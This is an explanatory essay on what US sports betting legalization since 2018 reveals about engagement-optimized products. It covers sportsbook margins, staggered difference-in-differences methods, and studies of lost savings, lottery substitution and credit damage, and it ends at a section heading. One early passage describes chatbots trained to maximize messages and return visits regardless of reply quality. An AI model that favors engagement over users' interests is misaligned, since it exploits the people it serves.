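# What legalized sports betting shows about the harms of products optimized for engagement

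## Legal sports betting since 2018 and how its effects are measured

Sports betting means betting money on the result of a sporting event or on something that happens during it. A sportsbook, or bookmaker, is the company that sets the odds and takes the bets. From 1992, a federal law confined legal sports betting in the United States almost entirely to Nevada. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) ended that ban and left the choice to the states. Most states now allow sports betting, mainly through phone apps. Americans bet $166.94 billion with commercial sportsbooks in 2025, according to industry association figures reported in Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*.

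States legalized sports betting at different times, and some never did. Economists can therefore compare people who gained a legal betting app with people who had none, and estimate how the app affected their savings, debts and health. These estimates are also useful outside gambling, because companies can design other software, including AI chatbots, the way they design betting apps, to get heavy use.

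### How the federal ban ended

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 (PASPA) made it unlawful for a state to license, authorize, operate or advertise betting on competitive sports. It let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue to enforce the ban, but did not make placing a bet a federal crime. It exempted existing betting in four states (casino betting in Nevada, sports lotteries or pools in the others) and gave New Jersey a year to set up betting in Atlantic City, but the state did not do so. By 2011, the city's casinos faced stiff competition and the state's voters had come to favor legal sports betting. The legislature legalized it at casinos and racetracks in 2012, but the leagues and the NCAA, which governs college sports, sued and won. In 2014 the legislature instead repealed parts of its old prohibition, and the lower courts ruled against it again.

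The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in May 2018. Justice Alito reasoned that repealing a ban is a way of authorizing the activity, so PASPA in effect dictated which of their own laws state legislatures could undo. The Constitution gives Congress no power to issue orders to state legislatures, a rule lawyers call the anticommandeering principle. Seven justices accepted this reasoning, and six agreed that the rest of the Act had to fall. The Court took no position on whether betting is good policy. Congress can still regulate sports gambling directly, but where it does not, "each State is free to act on its own", according to the opinion as quoted by SCOTUSblog.

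Legal sports betting outside Nevada began in Delaware in June 2018 (Coombs, Madonia and colleagues, 2026, *Gambling with State Budgets*). New Jersey launched online betting that August. States could allow retail betting, done in person at a counter or kiosk, online betting by phone and website, or both. According to *Sports Betting States*, Legal Sports Report's tracker of state laws, online betting launched in two states in 2018, six in 2019, three in 2020, five in each of the next three years, three in 2024, and Missouri on December 1, 2025. Including Nevada, that makes 31 states with online betting.

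Other sources give 38 or 39 states, mostly because they count different things. According to USAFacts' *How much revenue does sports betting generate?* and Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026), 39 states allow betting in some form. Six of these (Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, North Dakota and South Dakota) do not let residents bet from home, though Mississippi permits apps on casino premises. The count of 31 also leaves out Washington and Wisconsin, where tribes run the betting, although the same tracker marks both as online. Some research papers mix up the number of states with any legal betting and the number with online betting. *Sports Betting Across Borders* (Goss and Mangrum, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, states that 38 states have legalized mobile betting, but its simulation covers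 20 states that had not done so by early 2025, which leaves 30. Coombs and colleagues report 39 states with "some form of online sports betting" and elsewhere use the same number for betting of any kind.

The date a state enters the data as legal depends on whether a study counts any legal betting or only online betting. Delaware took its first retail bets in June 2018 and launched online betting in January 2024, so it becomes legal five and a half years earlier in a study of any legal betting. Nebraska is a legal state in that kind of study but a comparison state in a study of online betting. It will remain a comparison state for now, because voters there narrowly rejected online betting in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Nebraska voters block measures to legalize online sports betting*). Wisconsin's status is less settled, since opponents have challenged its tribal online betting law in court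 and the judge will hear arguments in April 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *Wisconsin Online Sports Betting Challenge Set for April Hearing*).

### How a sportsbook earns money

A sportsbook pays winners slightly less than a fair bet would. Suppose two teams are equally likely to win, and the sportsbook offers the same common price on each: stake $110 to win $100. A winner gets back the $110 stake and $100 on top. A fair coin-flip bet would add $110. The bettor's average result on each bet is therefore

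(0.5 × $100) − (0.5 × $110) = −$5,

or a loss of about 4.5 cents per dollar staked. From the sportsbook's side, if one customer backs each team, it collects $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10 whoever wins.

The odds also imply a probability. A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 must win 52.4 percent of the time (110 ÷ 210) to break even. When both teams have these odds, their implied chances add up to 104.8 percent. The true chances add up to 100, and the excess is the sportsbook's margin. Few customers do this calculation. The Stanford IFDM brief points out that the apps show what a winning bet pays but leave out both the probability and the house's cut. Luck also makes the margin hard to notice. People who make twenty of these bets will lose $100 on average, but about four in ten will come out ahead.

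The total amount staked is called the handle, and the share of it that the sportsbook keeps is called the hold. Commercial sportsbooks kept $16.89 billion in 2025, a hold of about 10 percent, according to Legal Sports Report. That is more than twice the margin on the coin-flip bet, largely because parlays, single bets that pay only if several outcomes all happen, have a much higher margin. Virginia's *December 2025 Sports Betting Report* shows that customers there staked nearly $711 million that month, 3.2 percent less than a year before, but the state collected 81 percent more tax because the operators' hold had risen.

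Revenue is handle times hold, so a sportsbook can grow by raising its margin or by getting people to stake more. It can increase stakes without new customers, because a customer who starts with $110 can keep betting whatever comes back, and the margin applies to every bet.

### What makes a product engagement-optimized

An engagement-optimized product is one whose maker selects its design, by experiment or by training, to increase how often people use it or how much time or money they spend on it. In an experiment, the company shows two versions of a screen to two random groups of users, keeps the version whose group returns more often or spends more, and then tests the next change. Even if each test changes little, several hundred of them move the product a long way towards whatever the company measures, and perhaps nobody on the staff could say which features were responsible.

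Training a chatbot can produce a similar result by a different mechanism. A chatbot is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developer changes to make higher-scoring replies more likely. If scores rise when users send more messages or come back the next day, training will favor replies that have that effect, regardless of their quality. A betting app and a chatbot can therefore both fit the definition.

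Whether a product is optimized for engagement depends on what its maker measured when choosing between versions. Popularity alone is not enough, since many people would open a weather app every morning even if nobody had tuned it for that. A chatbot whose developer scored it only on whether the code it wrote ran correctly would not qualify either, even if programmers used it all day. The definition does not assume harm, so whether products made this way hurt people is an empirical question. Researchers have the best chance of answering it with betting apps, because governments legalized them place by place.

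### Comparing changes between states

Comparing people who bet with people who don't is not a reliable way to measure the harm of betting, because the two groups differ to begin with. According to survey figures in the Stanford IFDM brief, weekly sports bettors average 41 years of age, against 52 for the whole population, and their households earn about $101,000, against $68,000. Any gap in debt could come from these differences in age or income. It could also arise because people in debt turn to betting as a way out.

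Comparing a state with itself before and after legalization also fails because other things change in the meantime. In the county figures that Goss and Mangrum draw from credit reports, median credit scores in states that had legalized mobile betting by early 2025 averaged 726.7 in early 2018 and 742.8 seven years later, a rise of 16.1 points. In states that had not legalized it, they rose 17.5 points, from 719.5 to 737.0. Something other than legalization raised scores in both groups, so the useful number is the difference between the two rises, about minus 1.4 points.

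That subtraction is the method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the legalizing state) − (change in the comparison state over the same period)

The steps are easier to follow with two invented states, Northland, which launches betting apps in 2021, and Southland, which launches them in 2023. The outcome is the delinquency rate, meaning the percentage of adults at least 90 days late on some debt. Because the states are invented, the table can also show what each state's rate would have been without betting, which researchers can't observe in real states.

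| Percent of adults delinquent | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland, recorded | 10.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Northland without betting | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Southland, recorded | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Southland without betting | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Between 2020 and 2022, delinquency rose by 1.5 points in Northland and by 1.0 point in Southland, which had no betting yet. The estimated effect is therefore 0.5 points. This matches the true effect in the second row, where Northland would have reached 11.0 without betting but reached 11.5. Southland's higher starting level did not affect the estimate, because the method uses only changes.

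The comparison worked because Southland's rise happened to equal the rise Northland would have had without legal betting. This is the parallel trends assumption, that places which adopt a policy and places which don't would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can test it directly, as Coombs and colleagues say of their own study, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. Researchers instead check whether the places followed similar trends before the policy. Suppose Northland was at 9.0 percent in 2018 and Southland at 10.0, and both rose by one point by 2020. That would make the assumption more plausible. If Northland had started at 8.5 and reached the same level in 2020, it would already have been gaining half a point on Southland every two years, and the whole 0.5-point "effect" of betting could be a continuation of that trend.

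Researchers usually present this check as an event study. They estimate the gap between legalizing and comparison places separately for each quarter or year, counting from the launch date and setting the period just before launch to zero. If the assumption holds, the estimates should be near zero before launch, and any change should begin afterwards. Goss and Mangrum plot six quarters before legalization and twelve after. The method also requires that people not react before launch. If they start betting on another site in the months between the law's passage and the launch, the "before" period already includes part of the effect.

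Flat trends before launch are good evidence, but imprecise estimates can miss a real drift, and something else could still start in the same month as betting. Coombs and colleagues, who study how betting affects state lotteries, worry that a state might have changed its lottery rules in the year it legalized sportsbooks. They rerun their estimates leaving out one state at a time to see whether any single state drives the result. The pandemic is a problem for studies of sports betting in general, because it stopped most American sport in the spring of 2020 and upset household finances for years. Goss and Mangrum exclude from their main averages the states that launched before 2020 and the second quarter of that year, and they report the unrestricted version in an appendix.

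The size of these studies can also make them look more precise than they are. Goss and Mangrum's spending data cover more than 80 million bank and card accounts, but accounts in the same state share one launch date and one state economy. The evidence is limited by the number of separate decisions to legalize, about thirty for online betting. Economists allow for this by "clustering" their standard errors, which means treating data from people in the same state as partly redundant, so margins of error stay wide even with enormous samples.

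### When states adopt at different dates

With two states and one launch, there is only one subtraction to do. Real studies have dozens of launches spread over seven years, a design called staggered difference-in-differences. For a long time economists handled it with a single regression:

outcome = a constant for each state + a constant for each year + β × (1 if betting is legal there that year, otherwise 0)

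The state constants account for permanent differences between states, the year constants account for changes that affect every state at once, and β is meant to be the effect of legalization. This method, which economists call two-way fixed effects, gives exactly the subtraction above when there is one launch and one comparison group. The estimate can be wrong when there are several launches, as the invented states show.

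Betting raised delinquency in every case: by 0.5 points in Northland in 2022, by 2.0 points there in 2024 as debts built up, and by 0.5 points in Southland in 2024. But a regression on the recorded rows of the table gives β = −0.25, so legalization appears to reduce delinquency by 0.25 points.

The negative number comes from a bad comparison. Southland changed its law between 2022 and 2024, so the regression uses Northland as the control for that period. Delinquency rose by 1.5 points in Southland and 2.5 in Northland, a difference of −1.0. But Northland already had legal betting, and the effect on delinquency there was still growing, from 0.5 to 2.0 points. The regression counts that growth as part of the normal trend Southland would have followed without legalization. Averaging this comparison (−1.0) with the good one (+0.5) gives −0.25.

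Econometricians call these "forbidden" comparisons. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains Andrew Goodman-Bacon's general result that the single β is a weighted average of all the two-group comparisons in the data, including those that use already-treated places as controls. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) applies his breakdown to state minimum-wage increases. About 57 percent of the weight fell on clean comparisons with untreated states, which averaged 0.006. Another 20 percent fell on forbidden comparisons, which averaged −0.006. The remaining comparisons, of earlier adopters with states that adopted later, averaged 0.001. The weighted average of all three groups is about 0.0025, less than half of the clean figure. The paper warns against reading the whole gap as bias, since the clean and forbidden comparisons cover different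 states and lengths of exposure.

Already-treated states make good controls if a policy's effect arrives at once and then stays constant, because a constant effect cancels out when comparing changes over time. The effects of sports betting are unlikely to follow this pattern. Goss and Mangrum find that deposits per person were still climbing three years after legalization, and missed payments come later than deposits. There are also fewer untreated states left for comparison. By the end of 2024 every northeastern state had legalized mobile betting, so the never-legal comparison group now comes from the West, the South and the Midwest.

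Using only places that have not yet legalized as controls fixes this problem. Suppose a third invented state, Midland, never legalizes, and its figure goes from 9.0 in 2020 to 10.0 in 2022 and 11.0 in 2024. Compared with Midland, Northland's rise of 4.0 points from 2020 to 2024 gives an effect of 2.0, and Southland's rise of 1.5 from 2022 to 2024 gives 0.5, both of which are correct. Newer estimators do this systematically. They find a separate effect for each group of states with the same launch date at each length of exposure, then average the effects using weights the researcher chooses openly. Goss and Mangrum use one of these estimators throughout, while Coombs and colleagues keep the old regression as their main model and run the newer ones as a check. Either practice can be sound. An estimate from the old regression without such a check deserves more suspicion, especially when it shows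 no effect.

### From the whole population to the people who bet

Credit reports don't record who gambles, so a study based on them measures the average change across all adults in a state with legal betting, most of whom never open a betting app. This is called an intention-to-treat effect, a term from medical trials, where researchers count everyone assigned to a drug whether or not they took it. It is the right number for a legislature, since a law applies to everybody. But it is of little use for judging the harm to individual bettors, because a small average may mean slight harm to many people or severe harm to a few.

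A simple division connects the two:

effect per new bettor = population effect ÷ take-up

Take-up is the share of the population that starts betting because of legalization. Suppose delinquency rises by 0.5 percentage points and take-up is 5 percent. Among 1,000 adults, 50 start betting and 5 more fall behind on a debt. If all 5 are new bettors, legalization raised delinquency among new bettors by 10 percentage points, twenty times the increase across the whole population.

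The formula assumes that legalization harms people only by turning them into bettors. But some people were already betting in a neighboring state or on an illegal site, and may bet more once an app is legal. Their new debts count in the top of the fraction but not the bottom, so the result is too high. A bettor who empties a joint account may also make a spouse late on a loan, which inflates the result too. Illegal betting can also make the result too low. If 20 of the 50 apparent new bettors just switched from an offshore site and bet as they did before, only 30 are new, and dividing by 50 understates the harm to each.

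The estimated effect per bettor also depends on what counts as betting. Goss and Mangrum count people who made at least one deposit in a given quarter, a share that legalization raises by about 3.1 percentage points. In surveys they cite, 10 or 15 percent of people said they had bet online in the past year. The survey figures measure how many people bet, not how many more bet because of legalization, but they give a sense of the range. Dividing the same 0.5-point effect by 3.1, 10 and 15 percent gives 16, 5 and 3.3 points per bettor. Someone who bet heavily for one season and then quit can still be behind on a car loan two years later, and a count of that quarter's depositors will miss that person.

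Goss and Mangrum name two further conditions. The people whom legalization draws into betting must not already have been on a different financial path from everyone else. And when researchers divide the effect in one age group by the take-up of the whole population, all ages must take up betting equally, which they don't. Young adults bet more, so the method exaggerates the effect per young bettor and understates it for the middle-aged. Dividing by a small take-up also magnifies error. If take-up is 5 percent, a population estimate of 0.5 points with a margin from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes an effect per bettor of 2 to 18 points, and uncertainty about take-up widens that range. Researchers can use such figures to judge whether the harm to a typical new bettor is large or small, but not to estimate it precisely.

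### Bettors who cross the border

Betting apps check where a phone is, not where its owner lives, so residents of a state without legal betting can drive over the border, open an account, place bets and go home. Goss and Mangrum reproduce a help page on which a leading sportsbook explains this to out-of-state customers. Such effects on people in a neighboring state are called spillovers, and they make that state a poor comparison group because some of its residents are also betting legally.

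In 2022, Northland had betting apps and Southland didn't. If enough Southlanders drove to Northland to bet that delinquency in Southland reached 12.1 percent instead of 12.0, Southland's rise would be 1.1 points, and the estimated effect in Northland would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 points, even though betting had done more harm in total. The effect would be underestimated again when Southland launched its own apps, because its "before" figure would already include some of the effect of betting.

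The simplest way to handle cross-border betting is to drop the counties along the border, but that misses people who drive from further away and excludes important places. One is Kansas City, Missouri, whose residents could bet legally by crossing into Kansas for more than three years before their own state allowed it. Goss and Mangrum keep border counties and give them a separate category. In each quarter, they classify a county as legal, not legal but near a legal state, or not legal and far from one, and use only the far counties as controls. They tried cut-offs for "near" from 10 to 100 miles and found that the extra betting faded to roughly nothing at about 60, so they keep counties within 60 miles out of the control group when measuring the effect of legalization itself. To measure the spillover, they look within 15 miles, where the trip is easy. They also have to assume that once a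 state launches its own apps, its neighbors' apps no longer affect betting there.

In their data, ignoring spillovers lowers the estimated take-up of betting itself by only about 6 percent. The wide buffer leaves as controls only counties deep inside states that did not legalize, and these may be less like the places that did. Distance is also becoming a weaker safeguard because prediction markets, exchanges that sell contracts on sports results and other events, operate in all 50 states. They traded $51 billion in contracts of all kinds in 2025, according to the Stanford IFDM brief. A Texan hundreds of miles from the nearest legal sportsbook can now stake money on a game from home, so it is hard to call any county in the most recent data unexposed.

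## From legal access to betting and lost savings

When a state allows betting apps, some residents start moving money into them almost at once. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Financial Economics*) tracks that money through households' bank and card records, and it is the main evidence on what people give up to bet. Its best-known estimate, the investment lost per dollar bet, fell from about two dollars in a 2024 draft to about 20 cents in the published version.

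For their November 2024 working paper, Baker and colleagues used records from a company that gathers transactions from banks and card issuers. They drew about 230,000 households at random from the tenth of the company's users with the most complete records, and followed them until September 2023. They identified betting by searching for transfers to 11 online sportsbooks. The records include income, spending and transfers to brokerage accounts, which people use to buy shares and funds, but not age, sex or retirement saving taken from pay before tax.

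The working paper uses a staggered difference-in-differences design covering 26 launches of online betting. It excludes counties without legal betting that border a state where it is legal, and it checks the older type of regression against a newer estimator, which gives similar results. It clusters standard errors by household and by state within each quarter, which treats one state's successive quarters as separate evidence and probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Coombs and colleagues cluster by state, which is more cautious.

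### Who bets and how much they deposit

In states with legal online betting, 13.9 percent of the households in the working paper's sample were bettors. Goss and Mangrum's quarterly count is lower, at about 3 percent, and surveys give higher figures. Siena/St. Bonaventure (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans had an active online betting account, though some may rarely put money in it. Gen Z and Millennials, who are under about 45, accounted for 88 percent of the online betting that Bank of America Institute (2026) observed in July.

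Bettors in the transaction data had roughly the same incomes, investments and card debt as non-bettors. But they were more than twice as likely to have bought cryptocurrency or overdrawn a bank account, and four times as likely to have played online poker or bought lottery tickets. Legal apps therefore disproportionately attracted people who already gambled.

Legalization raised deposits by $24.91 per household per quarter, averaged over everyone. Dividing by the share who bet gives the figure for a betting household:

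$24.91 ÷ 0.139 ≈ $179 per quarter

Few bettors deposit close to this average. Over the whole sample period, including the quarters before legalization, bettors deposited an average of $102 per quarter. The top third averaged $299 and the bottom third $1.39, which implies about $6 for the middle third, so the top third supplied about 98 percent of the money. If betting losses damage household finances, most of the damage should fall on the top third, which is under 5 percent of all households in states where betting is legal.

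Four-fifths of first-time bettors deposited again, and almost 40 percent did so more than ten times. Three years after legalization, bettors were depositing about eight times as much per quarter as they had at first. Baker and colleagues attribute this growth to causes including marketing, learning and, in some cases, addiction. Sportsbooks' launch offers may also explain part of it, because new customers with free bets need to deposit less at first. Averaged across all households, deposits rose for three years and then leveled off at around $60 per quarter.

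Goss and Mangrum's active bettors spend far more each, over $1,000 per quarter in recent data, according to International Business Times' *New York Fed Study Links Legal Sports Betting to Rising Credit Delinquencies*. But if 3 percent of people spend $1,000 a quarter, the average across everyone is about $30, so the totals from two separate sets of bank records are similar.

### Where the money comes from

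If a household's income stays the same, money it loses to a sportsbook has to come from one of three places:

money lost = cut in other spending + cut in saving + new borrowing

Frequent bettors spent more on restaurants, bars and cable television, so the first term in the equation was negative for these categories. Saving and borrowing had to cover this extra spending as well as the losses. Two of the researchers had expected people to pay for betting by going to fewer concerts, according to *Legalization of sports betting has led to households saving significantly less money*, a press release from BYU, their university. Betting would then have done little financial damage.

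In the published version, which uses about 184,000 households, legalization reduced net investment (deposits into brokerage accounts minus withdrawals) by 20 percent. The heaviest bettors cut their investment deposits by more than half. The working paper put the average fall at 14 percent, or $53 per quarter. Households in legalizing and comparison states invested similarly before launch, and the gap became noticeable over the following two to three years. This fits the slow growth of betting deposits, though other changes in a state's economy could also have affected investment over that time. Robinhood, a trading app popular with small speculators, accounted for only a minority of the fall, so most of the money would otherwise have gone into more ordinary investments.

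Some bettors may cut their investments because they think of betting as investing. One in five Americans, and two in five of Gen Z, see sports gambling as an investment tool, according to Bank of America research that Fortune (2026) reported. Joe Maloney of the American Gaming Association, the industry's trade group, told Fortune that customers see betting as entertainment and do not expect to profit. Both could be true of different customers, but the fall in investment is hard to explain if nearly everyone bets out of an entertainment budget.

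The working paper found larger effects among households with little financial slack, which it identified in two ways, by below-median saving over the previous year and by at least one overdraft in that year. Low-saving households increased their betting by about half as many dollars as high-saving households, but by about a third more as a share of income. Households with a recent overdraft increased theirs by more than three times as many dollars as households without one. Credit card balances of households with little slack rose by about $368 relative to other households, or 8 percent of the average balance. These households also used more of their available credit and overdrew their accounts more often.

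These results on constrained households are weaker evidence than the investment result. A household that starts to overdraw because it is betting will enter the constrained group a few months later, so heavy betting can cause the constraint as well as result from it. The card figures come from the roughly 15 percent of the sample with up to four snapshots of balances, and the figures for the quarters in between are estimates.

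Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026) estimate in *Wagering the Bread Money* that legalization in nine states left an additional 284,000 households short of food, with the effect lasting three to five months during each football season. According to a summary, *Legal Sports Betting Linked To Food Insecurity, Study Finds*, the share of people who had difficulty paying their usual expenses rose by 3.7 percentage points, and spending on eating out fell by $3.74 per week. The 3.7-point figure looks too large. If 13.9 percent of households bet, more than a quarter of them would have to be newly struggling with bills. If the harm falls only on the third who deposit almost all the money, about 80 percent of that group would have to be. The fall in eating out also conflicts with the rise in restaurant spending that Baker and colleagues found among frequent bettors. Occasional bettors could account for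 the difference, but they lose too little to have much reason to eat at home.

### Why the estimated loss per dollar fell

The table gives the main estimates from each version of Baker and colleagues' paper. The figures for the first draft come from Route Fifty's *Sports betting is soaking ‘financially constrained’ households* (2024), Front Office Sports' *New Study Shows ‘Far-Reaching’ Financial Pain of Sports Gambling* (2024) and Fortune.

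| Version | Households | Fall in net investment | Investment lost per $1 deposited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, July 2024 | 230,000 | nearly 14% | just over $2 |
| Working paper, November 2024 | 230,000 | 14% | just under $1 |
| Published paper, 2026 | 184,000 | 20% | about $0.20 |

The working paper's averages would still show investment falling by about $2 for every extra $1 deposited, since investment fell by $53 per quarter and deposits rose by $25. But that ratio would be too high if part of the fall in investment had another cause.

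The working paper therefore used another method to estimate the loss per dollar. Men do about three-quarters of sports betting, so it predicted the sex of each account holder and compared households within the same state and quarter. If investment fell more in men's accounts than in women's after legalization, betting is the likely reason. This method, called instrumental variables, uses a factor that affects betting to isolate the effects of betting. It gave a loss of just under $1 per dollar. The method fails if something else changed men's investing relative to women's at the same time, which is possible because many young men took up speculative trading in those years.

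The published estimate of 20 cents is easier to believe than the earlier ones. Bank of America Institute found that customers got back less than 75 cents of each dollar they sent to betting platforms in 2026. This suggests they lost more than 25 cents, or somewhat less if they left winnings in their accounts. A bettor who loses 25 cents could plausibly invest 20 cents less. To invest a full dollar less, they would also have to spend or put aside 75 cents elsewhere.

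The percentage fall in investment depends on how much people usually invest, and the loss per dollar depends on how much they bet, so the percentage can rise while the loss per dollar falls. BYU's press release gives the example of someone who halves a $200 quarterly deposit to a fund. At 20 cents per dollar, that $100 cut corresponds to $500 of betting deposits.

Older figures are still circulating. In July 2026, Semafor's *Sports betting takes a financial toll* reported the new version, then described "a separate study" with a loss of just over two dollars, which matches the first draft of the same paper. Walker and Evans complain in *How Bad Sports Betting Research Can Lead to Bad Sports Betting Regulations* that public debate has relied on three flawed working papers from 2024, and a tenfold revision lends that complaint some support. Investment falls in all three versions. The published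 abstract places the effects among "frequent bettors and low-savings households", while the 2024 abstract placed them among financially constrained households and also listed card debt, available credit and overdrafts.

The betting industry's main objection is that the pandemic distorted household finances in the same years. Comparing states already removes most of the effect of a nationwide shock, and the analysis also controls for the stimulus payments each household received. The objection would hold only if the pandemic changed investing differently in the states that legalized betting.

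### Whether betting replaces other gambling

Some of the money might also come from other gambling, in which case legalization does less harm than the growth of sportsbooks suggests. Baker and colleagues found no fall in lottery play or online poker. But Coombs and colleagues, using census figures for 42 states from 2012 to 2023, estimated that legal sports betting reduced net lottery revenue (sales minus prizes and running costs) by 13 percent, or by 10 percent after they allowed for changes in the adult population.

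The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Baker and colleagues could see only a small part of lottery spending. Most people buy tickets in shops, where a bank record shows only a payment to the shop, while state accounts include every ticket. A measure of who plays would also miss a drop from four tickets a week to three.

Coombs and colleagues also found that legalization had little effect on lotteries in the first years, followed by significant declines. Baker and colleagues' data ended less than two years after many of the launches they studied. This delay may explain some of the disagreement among the earlier studies that Coombs and colleagues review. One covered eighteen states and found no significant short-run effect on lotteries, while another found a modest decline in New York. Casinos may differ from lotteries. Sports Law Expert's *Sports Betting Boom* (2025) summarizes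 a study in which online betting did not reduce casino spending and may have increased it.

In *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, a report for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, Mandel (2025) argues that sports betting has not added to other gambling, because gambling's share of national consumer spending has not grown. Customers lost a net $13.7 billion to legal sportsbooks in 2024, up from $920 million five years earlier, but gambling of all kinds made up 1.04 percent of consumer spending in 2024, compared with 1.07 percent in 2017. According to the trade publication InGame, Mandel also cites surveys in which fewer people bought lottery tickets or visited casinos in 2024 than in 2018.

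Gambling's share of national consumption is too imprecise to settle the question. Americans spent roughly $20 trillion on consumption in 2024, so the $13.7 billion they lost on sports betting was about 0.07 percent of it. If sports betting had come entirely on top of other gambling, gambling's share would have risen from 1.07 to about 1.14 percent. It fell to 1.04, so other gambling's share fell by about 0.10 percentage points. Even if every dollar lost on sports had come from casinos and lotteries, that would explain only 0.07 of the 0.10. Something else was probably reducing other gambling's share, and without a comparison group Mandel cannot tell how much of the decline sportsbooks caused. He also considers a change of 0.03 points, nearly half the size of the whole sports betting market, too small to measure reliably.

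Using household surveys to compare states doesn't work either. Reason Foundation's *New data shows no surge in problem gambling following sports betting expansion* uses a federal spending survey in which people in states with online betting reported spending $28.50 per year on all gambling, compared with $60 in states with no sports betting. But Baker and colleagues put sportsbooks' 2023 revenue at $11 billion, or about $33 for every person in the country, including children and residents of states without legal betting. People in online betting states must have lost more than $28.50 on sports alone, so the survey misses much of what they spend.

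The lottery figures allow a rough estimate of how much money sports betting takes from other gambling. State lotteries earned $29.7 billion in net revenue in fiscal year 2024, according to Coombs and colleagues. If sports betting had reduced this revenue by 10 to 13 percent in every state, lotteries would have lost $3.3 billion to $4.4 billion, or about a quarter to a third of what sportsbooks won from customers in 2024. This estimate is high because the total includes states such as Texas, where sports betting is still illegal. At least two-thirds of sportsbooks' winnings therefore came from somewhere other than the lottery, which is consistent with the fall in investment that Baker and colleagues found.

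## Debt, missed payments and bankruptcy

People who bet money they would have saved have less left to cover unexpected bills, so some of them will miss loan payments. Two research teams have estimated how legal betting affected debt, using the repayment records that credit bureaus collect on Americans for lenders. Both find more missed payments. They also estimate the effect on credit scores, which run from 300 to 850 and which lenders use to predict whether somebody will repay. One team reports a fall of about 1 point and the other a fall of about 12.

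### Two panels of credit reports

Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, used the University of California's panel of credit reports, a 2 percent sample of American adults who have one. They removed people who had moved between states or had no active account, and followed the remaining 4.4 million or so every quarter from March 2016 to June 2023. They averaged the records by county and applied one of the newer staggered estimators. They ran each comparison once counting from the first legal sports bet of any kind, and once counting from the launch of online betting. The second version leaves out the nine states that had only retail betting.

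Goss and Mangrum studied only online betting, using the New York Fed's panel, a 5 percent sample of Equifax credit reports. Their main outcomes are the median credit score in each county and the delinquency rate. Debts take time to become delinquent, so their averages leave out the first four quarters after launch.

States that legalize betting may be short of money, and so may do less for residents in a crisis such as the pandemic. To check for this, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared 13 social assistance and pandemic policies between legalizing states and other states. The only significant difference was that unemployment benefits lasted longer in the legalizing states, which would make the harm from betting look smaller than it was.

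Hollenbeck and colleagues' margins of error are a bigger problem. They cluster standard errors by county rather than by state, which treats one state's legalization as dozens of separate experiments. Their standard error for the effect of any legal betting on credit scores is about 0.2 points. Goss and Mangrum, who cluster by state and by when an area first gained access, report 0.76 points for a similar outcome. With a standard error that large, Hollenbeck and colleagues could not have distinguished their 0.9-point fall from zero.

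### How a 3-point fall became 12

Hollenbeck and colleagues revised their estimates several times before publication. The July 2024 figures in the table come from Money's *Credit Scores Fall and Bankruptcies Climb in States With Legal Sports Gambling*, and the April 2025 figures come from *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook. *Management Science* has published the final version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*. The bankruptcy figure given here for that version comes from Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, an article from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family.

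| Version | Score, any legal betting | Score, online betting | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, July 2024 | −0.3% | about −0.9% | +28% |
| October 2024 | −0.9 points | −2.8 points | about +14% |
| April 2025 | −0.8 points | −2.75 points | about +10% |
| Published paper | −0.7 points | about −12 points | about +25% |

Some of these changes are only a matter of timing. Credit scores fell slowly, and the 0.3 percent figure is the drop about four years after legalization. The average drop over all the quarters since legalization was 0.12 percent, or 0.9 points. Similarly, *Research Summary*, a set of slides for the Minnesota Senate (Hollenbeck, 2025), gives a 27 percent rise in bankruptcies (0.0002 ÷ 0.00072), while a later slide gives an average effect of 0.0001, or a 14 percent rise. That effect is rounded to one digit, so the unrounded average could be anywhere from 7 to 21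 percent, a range that includes the 10 percent figure from April 2025.

The four-year figures are also based on very few states, because only New Jersey, West Virginia and Pennsylvania had launched online betting four years before the data ended. All three launched before the pandemic, when the industry was still small.

Timing does not explain the jump from 2.75 to 12 points. The earlier versions compared states with online betting to states without it, while the published paper estimates the effect of adding online betting in states that already had retail betting. This change should not make much difference, because the study finds that legal betting of any kind has a small effect on average. If retail betting has little effect, going from retail to online betting should have roughly the same effect as going from no legal betting to online betting, which the earlier versions estimated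 at under 3 points.

A more likely cause is a change in the comparison group. The natural comparison for a state that adds online betting is a state that still has only retail betting. Nine states were in that position by June 2023, including Mississippi, Montana, New Mexico and the Dakotas. If scores were rising faster there for unrelated reasons, the difference would look like harm from betting apps. Earlier differences in trend are also hard to check, because most states launched online betting within months of retail. The main exceptions are Arkansas and New York, where the gap was more than two years. The journal has posted the paper's data files, so other researchers can look for the source of the 12 points.

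The result for credit cards reversed between versions of the paper. In the October 2024 version, card delinquencies fell slightly after online betting arrived. The researchers suggested that lenders had protected themselves by cutting credit limits, which would also explain why the extra card debt in Baker and colleagues' data had not led to missed payments. Daily Citizen reports that card delinquencies rise by 27 percent in the published paper. An undated summary from the researchers' own institution, UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens’ Personal Financial Health Suffered*, gives 8 percent.

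The findings on who suffers most also changed. The first abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024) reproduces, reported larger effects on young men in low-income counties. By October, the abstract no longer included this claim, and Hollenbeck calls the evidence on subgroups "suggestive but inconclusive" in his slides. The later versions instead find that the harm falls mainly on people whose credit was already poor, with the largest effects among those with scores below 600.

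### Missed payments in the New York Fed study

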